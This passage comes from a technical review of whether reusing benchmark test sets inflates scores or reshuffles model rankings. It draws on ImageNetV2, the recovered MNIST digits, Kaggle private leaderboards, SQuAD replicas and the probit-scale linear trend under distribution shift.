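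The parametric model is meant to avoid the bias from the start. It assumes that the true frequencies in each dataset follow a blend of three beta distributions, and that each worker ticks an image at random with probability equal to the image's true frequency. Engstrom and colleagues found the blends that best explained the observed ticks, then fitted a smooth curve for how accuracy depends on true frequency. Combining that curve with ImageNet's distribution gives the 3.6-point estimate. The estimate was similar when they used fewer than half the workers or gave the model over four times as many parameters. It could still be wrong if the true frequencies don't follow distributions of this kind, but the jackknife, which relies on different assumptions, gives an answer within the parametric estimate's margin of error.

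### The order after the correction

The correction greatly reduces the drop but probably changes the order of the models very little. Engstrom and colleagues don't give a corrected ranking, but the corrected scores still lie close to a straight line when plotted against the original ones. The three versions of ImageNetV2 also suggest that the order would hold, since the models ranked in nearly the same order on all three, even though the versions differed far more in selection frequency than the correction requires.

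Before correction, the published scores of the newer models in this study look much like those from 2019. Among the ten best models on ImageNet, three pairs of neighbours swap places on ImageNetV2, and each pair was within 0.25 points on ImageNet. Rankings are less stable in the crowded middle of the table, where DPN-92 led DLA-102-X2 by 1.2 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 1.1 on ImageNetV2.

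The correction weakens the 2019 finding that leads grew on the replica. For the models in the later study, the slope of the line was 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it. With the corrected slope, a ten-point lead on ImageNet would become a lead of 9.2 to 11 points on a properly matched replica. There is therefore no clear evidence that leads either grow or shrink.

Differences in training data are a bigger threat to the ranking. Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on far more data scored one or two points above the line through standard ImageNet models. CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images, are further from the line. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), they lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. A CLIP model that tied with a standard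 model on ImageNet would be well ahead on the replica, so a single average correction can't describe every model family.

### What the last 3.6 points may contain

Bias from the way ImageNetV2 was built may also explain some of the remaining drop. The correction treats workers as interchangeable, but some tick more images than others whatever they are shown, and allowing for this might account for more of it. Engstrom and colleagues also suggest that workers' standards may have changed over the years. ImageNet's images satisfied the original workers and also did well with the later ones, whereas the new images only had to satisfy the later ones. That would favour the old images even if both groups were equally strict.

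The rest of the drop could come from adaptive overfitting, a real difference between the images, or both. The correction can't separate the two, because it provides no fresh images from ImageNet's own distribution. The new slope can't separate them either, because a slope of 1 fits a uniform inflation of the old scores and a uniform difference in difficulty equally well.

The result does make a large adaptivity gap less plausible. If the remaining differences between the images make the replica harder or have no effect, average overfitting is at most about 3.6 points, or 5.1 at the top of the margin of error. It could be larger only if the replica were easier in some way that selection frequency does not measure.

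Recht and colleagues appear not to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, whose authors include all four creators of ImageNetV2. Its scores for models and trained people, on 1,000 images from each set, count any valid label as correct:

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
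| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Best of the five people | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

Bad labels can't easily explain the models' drops, which persisted on pictures of objects, where labels are least ambiguous. One person scored 99.8% on the ImageNetV2 objects, while FixRes, the best model, fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

This doesn't refute the bias, though. A hurried crowd worker may skip an awkward photograph and a model may misread it, even if a trained person with a labelling guide gets it right. The study didn't adjust for selection frequency, so its drops of 5 to 8 points include any drop the matching caused. Anzaku and colleagues also note that it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 the study used. If some of the 1,000 images came from the easier versions, the comparison would understate the drop on the main version.

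A relabelling of ImageNet suggests that wrong labels could matter more than this. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to check all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. To estimate errors in ImageNetV2, they took the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the label on 11.15% of such images in ImageNetV2, compared with 4.74% in ImageNet under the new labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels, which gives at least 436 mislabelled images in ImageNetV2.

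That is 4.4% of ImageNetV2, more than the remaining drop of 3.6 points. Label errors may well explain part of that drop, but the 436 images can't simply be subtracted from it. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, which is in dispute. If both models make the same mistake more often on ImageNetV2, the method counts those mistakes as label errors. The comparison is also uneven, because the new ImageNet labels accept any of several objects in a picture while ImageNetV2 has one label per image. And workers tend not to select mislabelled images, so the correction for selection frequency has probably already removed some of their effect.

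### Building a replica without this bias

Anyone who matches new items to old ones on a noisy measurement should collect one set of ratings to choose the items and a separate set to check them. If Recht and colleagues had set some ratings aside, they could have seen, before scoring any models, that the new images were weaker. The average of the ratings used to choose the images can't show this.

Adding raters reduces the raw pool's share slowly. In the simple model with $a = b = 2$, reducing it to 1% takes 396 workers per image. It is cheaper to remove poor candidates first, using separate ratings, because this brings the pool closer to the original before the matching starts. Builders can also check for noise by repeating the matching with half their ratings. If model scores change noticeably, as they did when Engstrom and colleagues went from ten workers to five, noise is affecting the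 replica.

The bias makes the replica too hard when the candidates are worse on average than the original items, and too easy when they are better. The same problem can arise with text, for instance when someone matches new arithmetic questions to old ones by how often a few people solve them. If the builders publish every individual rating, others can check for the bias later, even if they never did.

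## Items held back from the original collection: MNIST, Kaggle and SQuAD

When a replica is built from scratch, as ImageNetV2 was, scores may drop because its items are harder than the originals. Items left over from the original collection largely avoid this problem because they come from nearly the same distribution as the test set. With 10,000 items in each set, a drop of five points would almost certainly mean adaptive overfitting or contamination.

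Few benchmark creators keep a reserve of items from their original collection. Competitions on the website Kaggle do so deliberately, whereas MNIST had a reserve only by accident. For SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the closest equivalent is the many source articles its creators left unused.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits in 1994 but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared. The scans they had worked from survived in NIST, a larger collection of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the missing digits from those scans.

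Yadav and Bottou worked from two published paragraphs that describe fairly precisely which digits went into MNIST, but not exactly how its creators cropped, shrank and centred them. They guessed at the processing, ran it on the scans behind the public training digits, and compared the results with the real ones. Many handwritten digits have nearly the same shape, so they relied on subtler details, such as the grey pixels along the edges of strokes. An algorithm then paired up the two sets of images, and the worst-matched pairs showed which steps were still wrong. In the final version, all but 147 of the 60,000 training images lined up without a shift, and those 147 were off by one pixel. They did not use the test digits for this tuning.

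To check the reconstruction, they trained LeNet5, an image network from the 1990s. It misclassified 0.82% of the original test digits and 0.81% of the rebuilt versions of the same digits, so the rebuilding itself made no real difference. On the 50,000 recovered digits, its error was 1.08%. Other models also did slightly worse on the recovered digits (the ranks are among these ten models):

| Model | Error on original test set (%) | Error on recovered digits (%) | Original rank | New rank |
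|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a (three networks combined) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 3 | 2 |
| TFKR-c | 0.46 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| TFKR-d | 0.58 | 0.69 | 5 | 5 |
| LeNet5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 6 | 7 |
| TFKR-b | 0.86 | 0.97 | 7 | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 8 | 8 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 | 9 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 10 | 10 |

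The models' ranking barely changed (Spearman's rho is 0.98). Two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and the models in each pair were only 0.04 percentage points apart on the original test set, or four images out of 10,000.

Yadav and Bottou conclude that reuse had made the test set a little less reliable, though far less than people feared. They may still overstate the effect, because all ten models were tested on the same 10,000 digits, and if those digits happened to be slightly easy, every model would look slightly too good. Nearest neighbours has very little to tune, yet it lost almost as much accuracy as LeNet5. The released digits also weren't quite a random sample, since about half came from just 48 Census Bureau employees, whose handwriting was very clean. Whatever the cause, no model in the table lost more than 0.41 points after 25 years of reuse.

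The settings that worked best on the original test set were also the best, or nearly the best, on the recovered digits. The best number of neighbours for nearest neighbours was the same on both sets, as were the best values of the support vector machine's two main settings. The exception was the network with one hidden layer, which did best with 700 units on the original digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones. But every size from 300 to 1,100 units performed about equally well on both, and a statistical test on the original digits found no significant difference between them. Yadav and Bottou attribute this stability to comparing models on the same digits, which makes the difference between two scores more reliable than either score.

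### Kaggle's private test sets

On Kaggle, organisations post a dataset and invite anyone to build the best model for it. Contestants receive the whole test set without its labels and submit a prediction for every item. Kaggle has secretly divided the items into a public part and a private part, usually at random. During the competition, contestants see their scores on the public part and can submit again. The private scores, revealed only at the end, decide the winner.

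This gives researchers the kind of held-back set that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lacked. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which they analyzed in three increasingly strict ways.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" first plots every Kaggle submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy, to look for the diminishing returns that overfitting would produce. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the line fitted to the points was close to the line on which the two accuracies are equal.

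Next, they looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, which should be the most overfitted. These are the four largest competitions:

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Scores of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Public and private agree |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public about 1 point too high |
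| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Public about 1 point too low |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Public and private agree |

Only the Allstate result looks like overfitting, and it is small.

In their strictest check, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gaps between public and private scores. For each submission, they calculated the probability that a random division of the items, given the same total number of mistakes, would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance were the only cause, this probability would be below 5% for about 5% of submissions. In three of the four largest competitions, it was below 5% for a larger share. Such gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which were made before the teams had any feedback to adapt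 to.

Adaptive overfitting would produce that ordering, so some probably occurred, but its effect may have been small. With 200,000 test items, even a tiny difference is too large to be chance. Many contestants also use the same software, so their submissions make similar mistakes and chance affects their scores in similar ways.

Finally, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the public–private difference over all submissions in each competition. Apart from five outliers, the averages fell between −2 and +2 points and were centred on zero. Widespread overfitting would have pushed them above zero.

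The outliers had other problems. In the worst, a competition to identify the surface under a robot, the organisers confirmed that the split wasn't properly random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so they contained much less independent information than 4,000 independent items would. A third had a public test set of 90 items, and the other two had private sets of 209 and 100. In these competitions the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have made it grow. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

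The 86 competitions scored in other ways looked similar, although Kaggle's data did not allow the same calculation of chance.

Roelofs and colleagues deliberately didn't study changes in rank, because when hundreds of contestants have almost the same score, noise alone can move someone far down the rankings. Their plots show that submissions with clearly better public scores generally had better private scores too, but not whether the first-place contestant's submission was really the best.

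### Who deserved first place

A 2014 Kaggle competition run by physicists shows how the top of a ranking can change. Contestants had to distinguish simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson from others that looked similar. According to the organisers' site, HiggsML, 1,785 teams took part. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) reports that the organisers gave the teams 250,000 collisions to learn from and held back more than 500,000 others for scoring.

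Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, the team said it had adjusted its model's parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's score varied with the number of collisions its model selected as likely Higgs events, and it peaked sharply at one number on the public data but not on the private data. The winner, Gabor Melis, had relied on careful cross-validation within the training data, and his public scores had no such peak.

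The competition's large test set did not prevent this, probably in part because of the scoring rule. The rule gave most weight to the collisions that a model was most confident about, so a small part of the test set largely determined each score.

Eighth out of 1,785 is in the top 0.5%, so the public leaderboard had identified a very good team, though not the best one. When researchers resampled the data to check the private ranking, Melis's first place was secure, but the teams in second and third could have swapped.

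Smaller test sets make such reversals more likely. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for AI agents in which several submissions tied for the top public planning score of 72.7. Three of them dropped 18 points on the hidden scenarios, while a submission with a public score of 45.5 rose to 63.6 and overtook them. The scores moved in steps of about nine points, as they would with 11 scenarios, so an 18-point drop would mean failing only two more scenarios.

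How large an improvement must be to be trusted therefore depends on the test. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) follows the decisions behind a single competition entry. It found that changes that gained more than about 0.01 on the public set of 103 images tended to help on the private set too, while a gain of 0.003 had only a 60–70% chance of being a real improvement.

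### Kaggle in more recent years

In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) reviewed 15 years of Kaggle competitions. They took the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores, divided it by the range of public scores in that competition, and averaged the results. The typical figure was 5–10%, or 2 to 4 points in a competition whose public scores ran from 50 to 90.

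This sounds worse than the 2019 findings, but the two measures aren't comparable. Bönisch and Losaria count a chance rise in score the same as a chance fall, so their figure would be above zero even if nobody overfitted. One very bad public score also widens the range and makes every difference look smaller. The review gives no sign that large gaps have become normal, but it can't show how much of the usual gap comes from overfitting.

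The worst cases again had unusual test data. In a competition to predict stock prices for the trading firm Optiver, the private scores came from real market data collected after submissions closed. A brain-tumour competition had only about 310 samples, and its scores were hard to distinguish from guessing.

In the M5 competition to forecast Walmart's sales, both overfitting and a real change in the data affected the rankings. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by a number such as 1.02 or 1.05 because this raised their public scores and sales had risen every June in earlier years. In June 2016 the usual rise didn't happen. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while some that hadn't used multipliers climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The multipliers would have done less harm if the private scores had covered the same weeks as the public ones.

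*KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a competition with 66 teams in which 65% scored lower on the private part, and teams with higher public scores tended to lose more (a correlation of −0.39). A negative correlation is expected even without overfitting to the public scores, because teams at the top of any noisy ranking got there partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new items.

### New questions for SQuAD

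The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. Each item pairs a Wikipedia passage with a question whose answer is a phrase in the passage. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a correct one. By 2020, researchers had been competing on SQuAD for almost four years.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) introduced four new test sets for SQuAD. The closest replica drew on 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 used for the original, with each article's text taken from around the date of SQuAD's release. The questions were new, so this replica is a little less clean than one made from finished items held back from the original collection. But crowd workers wrote them with the original instructions and interface,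 for the same inflation-adjusted pay. The main change was that each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

The other three sets used the same procedure on *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They deliberately introduce a distribution gap, and because only the source of the text changes, the gap is easier to interpret than usual. Each of the four sets has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The researchers ran more than 100 submitted models on them, and also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves:

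| New test set | Average change for models (F1 points) | Change for humans (F1 points) | Points gained per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.5 | −2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 |

Models scored only slightly lower on new SQuAD questions from Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, but the slope of new scores against original scores was 0.92, so better models lost slightly more, as overfitting would predict. XLNet, the top model, fell by 2.7 points, while an older model with a score of 77 fell by only 0.7.

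The human scores suggest an explanation other than years of tuning to the SQuAD test set. The researchers averaged 95.1 on SQuAD's own questions, the same as XLNet, and they also lost 2.7 points on the new ones, though they had done no such tuning. Some new questions were probably ambiguous or badly written, which most hurts the scores of those who were getting nearly everything right. When Miller and colleagues removed faulty questions and answers from the new set, the models' scores rose by 0.9 points on average and their order stayed the same.

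Model rankings were also similar on the old and new Wikipedia questions. XLNet stayed first, the same models made up the top nine, and the largest move among 104 models was 12 places. Spearman's rho, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.99.

On the *New York Times* questions, rho is still 0.98, yet XLNet fell from first to 34th, so the high correlation would not have helped someone who had chosen XLNet because it was first. XLNet lost 10.7 points, while a variant called XLNet-123, which had almost the same SQuAD score, lost only 2.2. XLNet's exact-match score fell far more, by about 40 points, which suggests that it often found the right part of the passage but marked the answer slightly wrongly. Miller and colleagues checked whether unusual punctuation characters were the cause and found that they were not.

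Training data also affected the size of the drop. Delphi, which was trained on five other question-answering datasets in addition to SQuAD, lost 6.7 points on Reddit, compared with 10.1 for XLNet-123, and moved from fourth place to first. Some other models with the same extra training gained little from it.

### Scores without answers

Kaggle contestants and developers of SQuAD models could see their test scores but not the test answers. MNIST's test answers were public, but Yadav and Bottou trained their models on a separate set of digits. These studies are therefore good tests of adaptive overfitting but weak tests of contamination.

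SQuAD gives some idea of what contamination would have looked like. Besides its hidden test set, it has a public development set of 10,570 questions with answers, which researchers used heavily to choose between versions of their models. Scores on the two sets still matched closely for all but three models. Those three showed obvious gaps, and all of them had trained directly on the development questions and answers.

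Even so, hiding the answers doesn't make a test set safe for unlimited use. ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract visual puzzles, kept one set of 100 tasks private. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Each score reveals a little about the answers, so a set of 100 tasks can be reused far fewer times before models overfit to it than the test sets in Kaggle's largest competitions, which have hundreds of thousands of items.

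Kaggle contestants also have an unusual reason to avoid overfitting. They know that a private test set will decide the prize, so overfitting the public one is likely to hurt their final ranking within months. A researcher who publishes a record score on an ordinary benchmark may never face a second test. The Kaggle results may therefore understate how much people overfit when no test data is held back. The SQuAD results are reassuring on this point, because the people who developed models for it had no reason to expect new questions, and their models still did almost as well on them.

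## Why reuse can spoil scores and leave the order intact

Developers reused the MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SQuAD test sets for years with little visible damage, though statistical theory allows for far more. Researchers have offered four explanations, which can all be true at once: developers mostly act on clear improvements, models make similar mistakes, comparing two models on the same items cancels much of the noise, and a single skill may account for most of the difference between models.

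### What the worst case allows

If $k$ models are fixed before anyone sees a score, the largest gap between a model's score on $n$ items and its true accuracy grows only like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact figure for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If each model's true accuracy is 75.6%, a researcher can test 257,397 such models and still be 95% sure that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

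With 50,000 images, a score has a standard error of about 0.19 points, so an error of a full point is 5.2 standard errors. Under a normal curve, an error that large happens about once in five million tries, so 257,397 tries give about a 5% chance of at least one.

This guarantee fails when the choice of each model depends on earlier scores. The worst error can then grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that an attacker can reach this rate by submitting many sets of coin-flip answers and taking a majority vote of the higher-scoring ones. On 50,000 yes/no items, about 100 random submissions would inflate the vote's score by one percentage point. With 257,397 submissions, the vote would score about 90%, even though every submission is random.

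Real development falls between these cases. Developers look at earlier scores before choosing the next model, so the reassuring bound doesn't strictly apply. But in the replica studies, scores and rankings behaved much more as they would if the bound applied.

### Developers who ignore small gains

Blum and Hardt were trying to design a safer leaderboard for competitions. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the contestant sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best score.

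If a leaderboard reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, a contestant can't adapt to the scores it withholds. With a margin of one point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A short list of when it improved, and to what value, therefore determines everything the contestant has learned from the leaderboard. That limits how many different models the contestant could end up submitting, so the argument for models fixed in advance applies to all of them at once.

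The resulting error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 8 points for 257,397 submissions on 50,000 items. This is a loose bound, but it would still be under 9 points with a thousand times as many submissions. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, since the Ladder gives no score for most submissions.

Blum and Hardt also built a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They attacked it and an ordinary Kaggle leaderboard with random submissions, using 4,000 hidden labels. The attack badly inflated the scores on the Kaggle leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, because the competition had produced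 little overfitting.

They suggest this may be why overfitting is often mild. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Recht and colleagues list this as one of two possible reasons they found so little overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

It is probably part of the answer, but researchers aren't that disciplined. They see every score to a decimal place or two, and the Higgs competition showed that a strong team will chase small gains if the leaderboard rewards them. The Ladder also doesn't fully protect a small test set. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated a contest with 120 cases, about a third of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the answer. The simulated attacker submitted models one variable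 at a time, kept the last variable that had improved the score, and started again with that variable included. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, when a worthless model should score about 1.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The coin-flip attack works because each submission gets lucky on different items. Image classifiers are much more alike than those submissions. Mania and colleagues took 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. The average pair agreed in this sense on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images and wrong about another 4.7%.

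If one model scores half a point too high because the test images happen to suit it, a similar model that gets mostly the same images right will probably score too high as well. Testing the second model therefore adds little risk of a new and larger error. The standard calculation does not account for this overlap and adds up the risks as if they were separate. Mania and colleagues did account for it, which let them fit about four times as many models, or roughly a million, within the one-point guarantee.

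Mania and colleagues also tried a stronger assumption, in which every model gets the easy images right and the models err independently on the rest. That raises the number to about 100 million. The assumption isn't quite true, because the models' mistakes on the harder images are related too, but the researchers expect that relation to make overfitting even less likely.

These figures are again for models fixed in advance. The bound for adaptively chosen models improves only if every model a developer might try is close to one of a fairly small number of representatives. In a favourable case, the error would grow like $\sqrt{\sqrt{k}/n}$, ignoring logarithms, so 10,000 adaptive choices would add only as much error as 100 do without this condition. Nobody can check the condition for a whole research field. The nearest evidence comes from an automated search for CIFAR-10 network designs that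 uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Its 20 highest-scoring designs had an average accuracy of 96.9% and agreed on 97.6% of images. They would have agreed on about 94% if their mistakes had been independent.

Why the models are so similar remains unclear. Recht and colleagues point out that developers test only a narrow range of candidates, namely networks that were trained by standard methods on one training set and fit it well. Such networks could still differ a lot in quality, since two models that agree on 85% of items can be up to 15 percentage points apart in accuracy. Mania and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left open whether other kinds of models are as similar.

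### Comparing two models on the same items

Shared mistakes also make a comparison between two models more reliable than either model's score. If a test set contains unusually easy digits, both models score too high, but the difference between their scores hardly changes. That difference depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 test digits, on which one model makes 200 errors and another makes 170:

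| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | 9,790 | 10 |
| Model 1 wrong | 40 | 160 |

The models differ on 50 digits. If they were equally good, each of those digits would be a coin flip, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The actual gap is 30, or 4.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in model 2's favour about once in 90,000 tries. The conclusion that model 2 is better therefore holds at the 95% level even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons.

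Separate error bars for the two models are much less informative. Model 1's error rate is 2.0% and model 2's is 1.7%, each plus or minus about 0.3 points, so the bars overlap from the first test. Correcting for 50 experiments widens model 1's bar to plus or minus 0.5 points, which easily includes model 2's error rate. Repeated testing therefore makes the absolute scores doubtful long before it makes the comparison doubtful.

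The advantage depends on the models making similar mistakes. If these two models made unrelated mistakes, they would differ on about 363 digits instead of 50, and a gap of 30 would be only 1.6 standard deviations, just short of significance even in a single test.

In the same calculation for ImageNet, two models that agree on 85% of the 50,000 images differ on 7,500, and a one-point lead would survive more than ten million comparisons. At 62% agreement, it would survive only about 350.

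The formula assumes that the researcher planned all the comparisons before making any, and nobody worked that way on MNIST or ImageNet. Adaptive choices would reduce these numbers by an amount the formula can't calculate. Pairing also deals only with chance in the draw of items. It doesn't help if one model has overfitted the test set more than the other, or if the replica's items happen to suit one of them better.

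### A model with one skill

None of this explains why the order held on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the images themselves had become harder for models. To show how that could happen, Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each item $i$ has a difficulty $\tau_i$ and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The probability that the classifier gets the item right is

$$\Phi(s_j - \tau_i),$$

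where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. A classifier gets an item right half the time if its skill equals the item's difficulty, and 84% of the time if its skill is one unit higher.

To find the classifier's accuracy on a whole test set, suppose that the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal number $Z$ is less than $s_j-\tau$, which is the same as the probability that $Z+\tau$ is less than $s_j$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The accuracy is therefore

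$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Converting to the probit scale removes the $\Phi$. If $a_{j1}$ and $a_{j2}$ are the classifier's probit accuracies on the original test set and the replica, then

$$a_{j1}=\frac{s_j-\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}, \qquad a_{j2}=\frac{s_j-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

Solving the first equation for $s_j$ and putting the result into the second gives a straight line:

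$$a_{j2} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;a_{j1} + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

The slope is always positive, so apart from sampling error, the order can't change, however much harder the replica is. If the difficulties are equally spread in both sets, the slope is exactly 1, and every classifier moves down the probit scale by the same distance.

That is very nearly what happened on CIFAR-10. Here are three of the published results, with shifts calculated before rounding:

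| Model | Original score | Replica score | Points lost | Original (probit) | Replica (probit) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.14 | 1.70 | −0.45 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 1.51 | 1.05 | −0.47 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.06 | 0.62 | −0.45 |

The losses in percentage points differ by a factor of four, but the shifts on the probit scale are almost identical. Subtracting 0.45 from each original score on that scale predicts replica scores of 95.5, 85.6 and 73.0. In percentages, a line from the lowest of these predictions to the highest has a slope of 1.76, close to the 1.69 that Recht and colleagues fitted to all 34 models. Their slope is therefore largely the effect of a uniform rise in difficulty on scores near 100%. For models scoring around 50%, the same shift would shrink a one-point lead to 0.9 points.

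Without the steep slope, the case against growing overfitting is weaker, but it still holds. If years of tuning had inflated the newest models' scores the most, those scores should have dropped the most on the probit scale, but they didn't.

Recht and colleagues stress that they offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Other curves would also produce a straight line. But some later evidence fits the idea that difficulty changed. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) introduces a score for how confusing an image is to models. The least confusing images made up a larger share of the original test sets than of altered or newly collected ones, and models made more errors on more confusing images. This difference in the mix was a major source of the drop in accuracy.

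The assumption of one skill is harder to defend. It implies that two models with equal scores on the original test set have equal expected scores on any replica. A single skill can't explain why XLNet's score fell far more than XLNet-123's on the *New York Times* questions when the two were nearly tied on SQuAD.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive a linear trend without assuming a single skill. They assume only that models agree more often than their accuracies imply, as Mania and colleagues had found on ImageNet. They show that the trend must then appear unless the data change greatly.

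### Where the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues looked for the straight line well beyond replicas. On the probit scale it fits many kinds of new data, though not all:

| Original data | What changed in the new data | Variation explained by a line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 98.4% |
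| Rendered household objects | Lighting and texture | 97.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 88.1% |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise, equal and independent in every pixel | 44% |
| Tumour tissue | A different hospital | No clear line |

The tissue images, from the Camelyon17 dataset, are the most worrying case. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumour, and the new hospital stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each design over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The original scores would have been almost no help in choosing among these models for the new hospital.

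In its account of Hardt's 2025 book on benchmarks, the Max Planck Institute calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". That seems fair for ImageNet and similar benchmarks, but it would be dangerous for a hospital to judge a model mainly by its ranking.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory that accounts for some of these differences. Imagine two classes of data, each forming a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A model separates the clouds with a flat boundary, defined by a direction $\theta$. The new data have centres scaled by $\alpha$ and pushed a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and their spread is multiplied by $\gamma$. A model's probit accuracy then changes from $a$ to

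$$a' = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,a + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta).$$

Only the last term differs between models with the same original score. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so the cosine is close to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With that many dimensions and $\beta/\gamma\sigma = 1$, the last term is below 0.05 with at least 95% probability, so the models lie close to a line.

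The theory also suggests why some models may not fall on the line. An adversary who knows the models can choose $\Delta$ to lower the accuracy of some more than others. Models pretrained on other data may already have learned something about $\Delta$, which would put them above the line. This may be why networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife photographs, although they stayed on the usual one for satellite images.

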